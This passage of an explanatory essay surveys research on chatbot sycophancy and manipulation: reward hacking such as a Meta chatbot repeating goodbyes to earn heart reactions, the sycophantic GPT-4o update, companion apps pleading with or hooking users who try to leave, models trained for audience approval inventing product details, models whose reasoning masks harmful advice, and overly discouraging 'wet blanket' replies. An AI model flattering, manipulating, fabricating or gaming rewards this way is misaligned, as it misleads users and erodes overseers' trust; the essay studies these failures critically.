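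When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but someone who checked it for an intention to harm would usually have found apparent concern for the user instead.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that their setting for risky advice was unrealistic, because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they acted harmfully. They also argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice, which seems plausible. The experiment shows what behavior this kind of training can produce if such feedback exists, but not how common that feedback is or how strong the effect would be alongside other rewards. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters,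 also became much more harmful after the same training. All of these models are small and old by current standards.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) later studied real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot at Meta partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They built a reward model that predicted these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

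The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Hearts are rare, so this was a rise from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. That version's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and its helpfulness score dropped by 4%.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells coincided with high rewards, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said it repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, a change that is harder to spot than repeated goodbyes.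 The payroll worker needed a chatbot that would ask about her savings, and training on hearts appears to discourage such questions.

The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be more open to influence. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation but not by type of user, so they can't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. The study does show that training on real users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner in ways its developers didn't want, even when they also reward helpfulness and safety.

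### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a much more public example, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions. Urging impulsive actions is very close to what the chatbot did in the job example.

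By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

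The same bias affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts. But those ratings couldn't reveal the problem if users liked being flattered.

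This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't rerun the training to see how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the role of its own choices, and the account fits the formula well, since weakening a reward that opposes flattery has much the same effect as strengthening one that favours it. It is also fairly clear that nobody intended the result, because OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy.

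### Which stage of training is responsible?

The evidence so far suggests that training on human approval can increase sycophancy, but that doesn't mean most of the sycophancy in a finished chatbot comes from this training. The habit could begin earlier, in pre-training or during fine-tuning on example answers.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks after every stage of their training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after the preference stage.

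The benchmark most relevant to everyday advice measures, among other things, how often a model offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The base models did these things in 41–53% of cases. Fine-tuning on examples raised the rate to about 75–84%, and after the preference stage it was 74–88%. For this kind of sycophancy, most of the increase happened before preference training.

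That doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the example answers, so a habit that began with human raters could reach a new model through those answers. Yang and colleagues say their method can't detect this. As a preliminary check, they looked at one dataset of human preferences and found a weaker sign of sycophancy in it than in the models' own training data. But in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference-stage data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

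Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one of the same models, OLMo 3, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked it factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% of the time afterwards.

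The jump seems to come from the models that supplied the training answers, not from flattery in the data. For much of this stage, OLMo's developers used answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the preferred ones and answers from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the rejected ones. The large model gives better answers, but it also gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often, and training on the difference between them seems to have passed on both traits. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models, and the gap in sycophancy between the two models in a pair explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results.

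The individual examples looked harmless. Only 11 conversations in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports that neither AI judges nor tools that read a model's internal activity found much sycophancy in the data, and that removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

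No human rater preferred a sycophantic answer in those pairs, which complicates the explanation that sycophancy comes from training on human approval. The developers used a stronger model as their guide to better answers, and the trained model learned its sycophancy along with its quality. This was even more unwitting than the GPT-4o episode, because careful reading of the training data would not have revealed the habit.

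The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in to pushback during its preference stage, and that OLMo 3 became more likely to. OLMo 3's increase was only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' test, probably because their rebuttals were more forceful, escalating to made-up justifications and citations. OLMo 3 already gave in to them about 60% of the time before the preference stage, which left less room for an increase.

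Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain more of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families. When the prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, even base models moved towards it, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Models learn this deference from human text, and some of it is sensible. But when a user replied that an answer seemed wrong, without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answer. Every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model.

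The models already gave in to users after fine-tuning on examples. The preference stage then reduced this in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so its effect depends on the data and the method. Yao and colleagues also found that when the user named a different answer, most of the post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones, which a model weighing evidence would not do.

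These studies mostly concern facts and small models, and none of them traces the origin of a habit as specific as telling users that most people never find the courage to ask their question. Still, they make it unlikely that human approval is the only source of such habits, or even the main one in every model. Models can learn them from raters, but also by imitating human text and other models.

### Would better raters and written principles solve the problem?

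If biased preferences cause the problem, developers could try to collect better ones. The formula supports this, because a 60% preference for balanced answers would nearly eliminate the flattering one. The corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment also supports it, because training taught the model to answer correctly once the reward model had access to the passage. Developers could give raters of career advice the closure rates for new firms, more time, and an instruction to check whether the reply included a question about savings. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, since a model generally has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer.

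*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that asking raters which of two answers is better loses most of what they know but still records their liking for agreement, so no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. This argument is theoretical, and it seems too strong, given that the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment favoured correction on most prompts. But the paper's recommendation to train on prohibitions instead has some merit, because it is much easier for a rater to check whether a reply praises someone merely for asking a question than whether it gives the best advice.

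Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. In the two-answer example, a penalty equal to the reward gap, 0.405, keeps the flattering answer at 20%. They prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't tested how it would affect a model's other qualities. The penalty also requires software that reliably recognises agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees by emphasising some facts over others. If Yang and colleagues are right about where most sycophancy comes from, preventing an increase at the preference stage would leave a lot of it in place.

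Written principles have a mixed record. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the company wasn't testing for sycophancy before release. It has since promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. An AI system that applies the principles in place of human raters may avoid some of their biases, but it can have its own. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a filter with written principles did not clearly improve on a plainer one.

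Still, newer models suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably when they measure it and work on it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. The harm rates that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found in ten frontier models show that progress on sycophancy doesn't remove every bad habit.

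Anthropic also found a slight rise in what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A payroll worker with a year's savings and two clients waiting could get such a reply, and it might talk her out of a sensible plan.

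## What do engagement and revenue goals add?

Training on approval rewards a reply for pleasing someone once. A company also wants its users to come back, and to pay or see advertisements when they do. Engagement means how much and how often people use a product, and companies measure it by visits, messages or time spent. In the job example, the deployer only wanted customers to return. That is an ordinary business aim, but it can change what a chatbot writes even if nobody at the company asks for manipulative text.

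### From a metric to a sentence

Suppose the company tracks the share of users who return within a week, and a product manager tests two system prompts on 100,000 users each. One asks for a helpful assistant, and the other for a warm, curious companion who takes an interest in the user's life. The return rate is 40% with the first prompt and 41% with the second, so the company keeps the companion prompt.

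Nobody could spot a difference of one percentage point by reading transcripts. But with groups this large, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.2 points, so the difference is almost certainly real. With 1,000 users per group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The developer of a popular chatbot can therefore select for very slight effects on users, and can run a new test every week. The test doesn't show why the companion did better. It may have asked useful questions about people's savings, or it may have flattered them and ended every answer with a question that felt rude to ignore.

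In Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns*, Harry Brignull, the designer who coined "dark pattern", describes the same kind of test on a shop's website. Visitors to one version of a page read that 20 other people are looking at an item, and visitors to the other read that only two are left in stock. The software reports which version performed better but doesn't check whether only two items are really left.

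At that point, someone can still look at the winner and reject it. Brignull worries more about cases where no one reviews it. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* discusses advertising tools from Facebook and Google that test several variants and automatically adopt the best performer. If that variant is deceptive, it goes live without anyone checking it, which is how Klenk's website owner could end up with a dark pattern.

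Brignull also predicted that AI design tools would reproduce the deceptive patterns on the websites they learned from. Zinke-Wehlmann's review of 28 studies, *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (2026), reports evidence for this. When Krauß and colleagues used neutral prompts to ask language models for websites, the sites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as a hard-to-find opt-out.

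A chatbot is harder to inspect than a web page because it writes new sentences for every user. A reviewer who read the companion prompt would see a request for warmth and curiosity and would probably approve it. The problem might appear only when a user tries to leave and the curious companion asks another question. According to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

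### What companion apps say when users leave

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond to a goodbye. Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said she wants to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the rate rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

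The researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged 200 replies from each app. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation.

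They then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. In another, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit |
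|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| The companion needs the user and will suffer | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| A hook, such as having one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, and the categories overlap slightly. People stayed in the chat for an average of 98 seconds after the hook, compared with 16 after a neutral reply. The paper's headline claim is that these tactics increase engagement up to 14 times, but that figure is high partly because people wrote so little after a polite farewell.

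Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger helped explain why people replied to all of the tactics, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to go, and many were polite. One reassured a pleading companion, "You have been more than enough." A third experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment.

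An extra minute and a half in a paid experiment is a small harm, and the test of the apps used simulated users and very short chats. It is also unclear whether anyone intended the behaviour, which De Freitas and colleagues say could have come from optimising the model, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users, so some of the clinginess could come from users who wanted to write dramatic characters. Such a character might then have become popular partly because people found it hard to leave, without anyone at the company choosing the tactic.

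### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether training for commercial success makes a model less truthful. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

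For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the trained models against the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to compare each message with its source and look for misleading or harmful content.

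In the clearest case, Qwen's social media posts after training beat the original model's posts 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Its campaign statements won 53% of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 5.7% to 7.2%. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time, and misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. El and Zou's summary reports these changes as relative increases, including one of 188.6%, which makes them sound larger than they are. Most of the messages contained no disinformation or misrepresentation before or after training.

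Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though the posts became more popular. Training to win doesn't always increase disinformation, and its effects depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of giving them biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still rose. Disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

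In one example, the pressure changed what a model claimed about a watch case. The original model's pitch made no claim about the material. After the first kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After the second, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone and nobody had asked the model to invent a material. Pitches with appealing details had presumably won more often, and the training didn't distinguish true details from false ones.

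Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated shoppers received the product. A customer who opens the parcel and finds a hard plastic case can return it and write an angry review. El and Zou accept that real users may punish fabrications in ways their simulated audience could not. The result therefore applies best where people can't check a claim until much later, if at all, as with the payroll worker, who would need a year or two to find out whether her advice was good.

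### Which patterns do users notice?

Customers can punish manipulation only if they notice it. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, who each read 11 pairs of chatbot replies. Only one reply in each pair contained a manipulative pattern. Without revealing this, the researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

When a question about bedroom lighting produced a list of products with prices, 31 of the 34 people noticed the selling, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed padding, which means needless length or follow-up questions that prolong the conversation. Those who missed these patterns often took the flattery for politeness and the padding for thoroughness.

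In another pair, a chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication. One participant found this "heart-warming" until she compared it with the more careful reply, and then felt deceived. Others recognised a pattern and didn't mind. One described a chatbot's flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". That seems reasonable for a compliment in a casual chat, but less so when a chatbot offers the compliment in place of a reason to resign.

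The sample was small and young, and many participants studied computing or design. They also saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, which ordinary users never do, so people probably miss more manipulation in everyday use. If the pattern holds more widely, users are well prepared for a chatbot that tries to sell them something but much less prepared for one that tries to keep them talking.

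### Advertising and time spent

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. By October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ad business had already reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system that matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements. Users can turn this personalisation off. OpenAI labels advertisements, keeps them separate from the answer and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. It does not show advertisements to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Users can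 avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free one.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." These commitments are clear, but they bind only OpenAI, and other developers may have different policies. The second commitment covers only time spent, so a company could keep it and still compare versions of its model by how many people return each week.

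Suppose the payroll worker sees an advertisement for bookkeeping software below the advice to resign. If the separation between advertisements and answers works, the advertiser had no influence on that advice. Keeping advertising revenue from influencing later decisions about the model is harder. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can aim for views, clicks or conversions, which are actions such as purchases. Someone who has just decided to start a business is a better prospect than someone who has gone away to check her savings. If managers compared two versions of the model and saw advertising revenue among the results, they could end up preferring the version that makes people decide faster, even if no advertisement ever influenced an answer.

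There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it would go against the company's stated principles. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks more generally how users could trust a model's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. Shi and colleagues' interviews suggest that such measures are also limited because users can't lose trust over a habit they haven't noticed.

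Newer advertising formats may also be harder to keep separate from the chatbot's answers. CNA reports that in September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company's plan to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. A box under an answer is easy to recognise as an advertisement, but a sponsored agent advertises through the conversation itself. A visible label would meet the norm of openness about aims, but the agent could still flatter people or leave out the drawbacks of a purchase.

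### Value or capture?

High engagement is often a good sign, because people return to a chatbot that fixes their code or explains a letter from the tax office. A company that ignored this would build worse products. Subscriptions may also give a company some reason to answer well without prolonging the conversation, since a subscriber usually pays the same each month for ten messages or a thousand, and every message adds to the company's computing costs. OpenAI describes its long-term aim as building products that people find valuable enough to pay for. Reputation matters too, as the quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

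These arguments are strongest when customers can tell good answers from bad ones. A programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run, but a lonely person paying for company might see a companion that begs her to stay as part of the service. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, all but Flourish sold premium features. Replika had no advertisements, yet it produced manipulative goodbyes more than twice as often as Chai, which had them. Six apps are too few to show which business model is safer, but charging customers clearly doesn't prevent manipulation.

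The same study suggests that concern for their reputation gives companies a reason to avoid crude tactics, but not subtle ones. Pleading with users or restraining them, as with the grabbed arm, made people much more likely to say they would quit. The "one more thing" hook did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. That neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the hook look better by comparison. Still, a company that tracked both retention and complaints would have good reason to drop the crude tactics and keep the hook.

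Measuring total use doesn't separate value from capture, meaning use that people would not endorse on reflection. A better test would remove one habit, such as the closing question, for a random half of users over several weeks. If those users sent fewer messages but solved as many problems and were just as satisfied a month later, the habit had mostly been taking up their time. If they got less done or asked for it back, it had been useful. De Freitas and colleagues made a small version of this comparison in their third experiment. People who received the hook stayed longer than people who received a neutral goodbye, but both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing, roughly 57 out of 100.

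The timing of the questions matters, because a rating given right after a compliment may reflect only the compliment. Averages could also hide the results for a minority who are lonely or in distress, so researchers would need to look at those users separately. For advice about large decisions, they would have to ask people months later whether they still thought they had chosen well.

Most of this requires data that only the companies have. Outsiders could partially check the effect of advertising by asking ChatGPT the same questions many times from free accounts and from paid accounts without ads. If the free accounts received more recommendations to buy things, and the difference remained when both accounts used the same model, that would be strong evidence against the promised separation. Matching answers would be less informative, since revenue goals could have shaped a model that both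 groups use.

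## Why do people trust fluent answers, and when is that trust a problem?

The more people trust a slanted answer, the more it matters. The payroll worker will probably judge the answer partly by how it sounds, as most people do with advice from a stranger.

### Signals that cost nothing

People who know a subject can usually explain it clearly, confidently, in detail and without long pauses. Politeness is weaker evidence of knowledge, but it suggests goodwill. These cues are useful because they take some effort to fake. Someone who has never run a business will probably become vague after a few questions about tax, and would need at least an evening to learn enough to keep answering.

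A language model can produce all of these cues whether or not its answer is right. Lange (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems don't show the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a question is beyond a human expert's knowledge. Some answers do express uncertainty, but a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one.

An experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, suggests that people are worse than AI models at defending false answers. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. Human advisers won 65% of these conversations when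 defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The smaller drop for GPT-5 could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if a model can defend false answers more easily than a person can. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' and arrived nearly five times as fast per character.

Mentioning an authority is another easy way to make an answer seem trustworthy. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot replies from real conversations. Software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the replies, but only 1.33% of the replies contained a written web address. The software often detected appeals that weren't there, and the saved records may have lost some links. Even after a rough correction for the false detections, replies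 with such appeals outnumbered those with web addresses by about 16 to 1. Users questioned or disputed the reply in their next message 28.7% of the time.

### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. Across the main experiments, 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which users normally don't see.

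They found a "calibration gap," meaning that the model's own confidence matched its accuracy much better than people's did. To measure the mismatch, they grouped answers by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 55% of them are. She gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and half are right. Her error is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10, or 25 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the participants' error was about 29 points, mostly because they were too confident.

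They also found a "discrimination gap" between how well people and the models could tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so the models had useful information about their mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

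The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of theirs right. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident. But this doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. The explanations were around 100 words, around 30 words, or a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was. Participants who read the long explanations picked out the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 57% for the single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

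Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models sound surer than they should. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may encourage models to write them. A model that has already given an answer may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer. All three models are now old, and the questions had short factual answers, so the gaps could be much larger or smaller for a current model giving career advice.

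### Saying "I'm not sure"

Wording can narrow both gaps. Participants were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, both gaps shrank. Participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model, so their own answers did not become more accurate. Outside an experiment, they could have looked the answer up, so a warning would probably be more useful.

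Later research suggests that how a model expresses uncertainty matters a lot. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Showing it for relations within the answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Some users may treat a careful-looking display as a substitute for checking. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that hedges in a long answer still leave readers to work out which uncertain parts matter for their task. For example, adding "results vary" to the chatbot's advice to resign would have told the payroll worker very little, while "this depends mostly on your savings" would have told her what to check.

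A chatbot that always has an answer may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI system almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

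Some participants in that experiment gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. They should have answered only when they thought they were probably right. Those with access to AI still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right, so they lost about six cents per question on average.

Trust in an assistant can be reasonable even when it leads to a false belief. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants' trust can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model. An assistant that knows a lot about films is normally worth listening to about films, and more capable models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

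The trust found in experiments by Shaw and Nave, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is harder to defend in this way. Their 1,372 participants worked on short reasoning puzzles, which people can often solve by thinking a little longer. Faulty AI advice still led to lower accuracy than working without AI, and consulting the AI raised participants' confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with very little scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement.

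### Why chatbots seem impartial

Users see no obvious reason to discount a chatbot's advice, since it earns no commission and has no grudge against them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Li showing that people see algorithmic decisions as less driven by self-interest than human ones. It adds that an encyclopedic tone and frequent mentions of "studies" can make a chatbot's advice sound like scientific consensus. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that people who distrust the humans around them may turn to AI because it seems more neutral. If the payroll worker's sister always advises caution and her manager wants her to stay, the chatbot may seem like the only adviser without a stake in her decision.

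This is partly true, since the chatbot has no stake in whether she resigns. But its advice can still be slanted, because training can leave a model with a tendency to favor bold career moves, even when this serves nobody. Unwitting manipulation is therefore difficult to guard against, because someone who looks for a hidden motive will find none and may wrongly conclude that the advice is balanced. Even flattering feedback can seem impartial, since some participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) praised the AI's feedback as unbiased.

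Chatbots seem to be more persuasive when people see them as neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, and the strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%. Those participants also wrote more and argued back more often. Their scepticism probably left them less well informed, because ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus.

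### Treating a chatbot like a person

Klenk describes a woman in a café talking to a chatbot as if it were an old friend. It reassured her when she lost her job, and it never interrupts. Klenk argues that generative AI invites people to experience its output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding, much as a chair invites people to sit. Klenk calls this invitation "experience-as-real". The woman may know that she is talking to software and still respond to it as she would to a friend, so experience-as-real doesn't depend on a false belief.

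Trusting fluent answers is natural, but it can mislead people about what a model can do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people generalise from what they have seen. We expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to construct sentences well, and we form beliefs about language models in a similar way. A user who has seen a chatbot write an excellent cover letter may assume it also knows how small businesses fail. In a person, that sort of general competence often goes with good sense about careers, but in a model the two may be less closely related.

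In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Judith Simon distinguishes four ways generative AI can deceive people. Simon includes cases where no one intends to deceive, partly because the effects can be just as bad.

| What people are wrong about | Example | Does it apply to the payroll worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are talking to | A client thinks a chatbot is a human therapist | No, she knows it is a chatbot |
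| What the system is capable of | A user believes that a chatbot feels empathy | Possibly, if the praise makes her feel that it understands her |
| Content made with AI | A reader believes a faked video or an invented reference | Not in the usual sense, since the figures could all be accurate |
| How AI works inside other software | Someone takes newly generated text for a search result | Possibly, if she assumes that the chatbot looked up the figures |

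Telling people that they are talking to a machine would correct only the mistaken belief that they are talking to a person. In the experiment with human and AI advisers, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognized that it was an AI, and it still persuaded them more often than the human advisers persuaded their partners. Simon also recalls that people credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with intelligence and empathy even when they knew it was a program.

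### The case for deferring

Trusting a chatbot can be reasonable, because nobody can learn everything for themselves. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe that we all depend on the testimony and expertise of others. If a model is more reliable than the person who consults it, following its advice is usually that person's best way to be right.

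Lange calls this the track-record argument. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in six out of seven of those cases. The user will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the chatbot, but only 75% of the time if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. So compromising with the chatbot can be worse than deferring to it.

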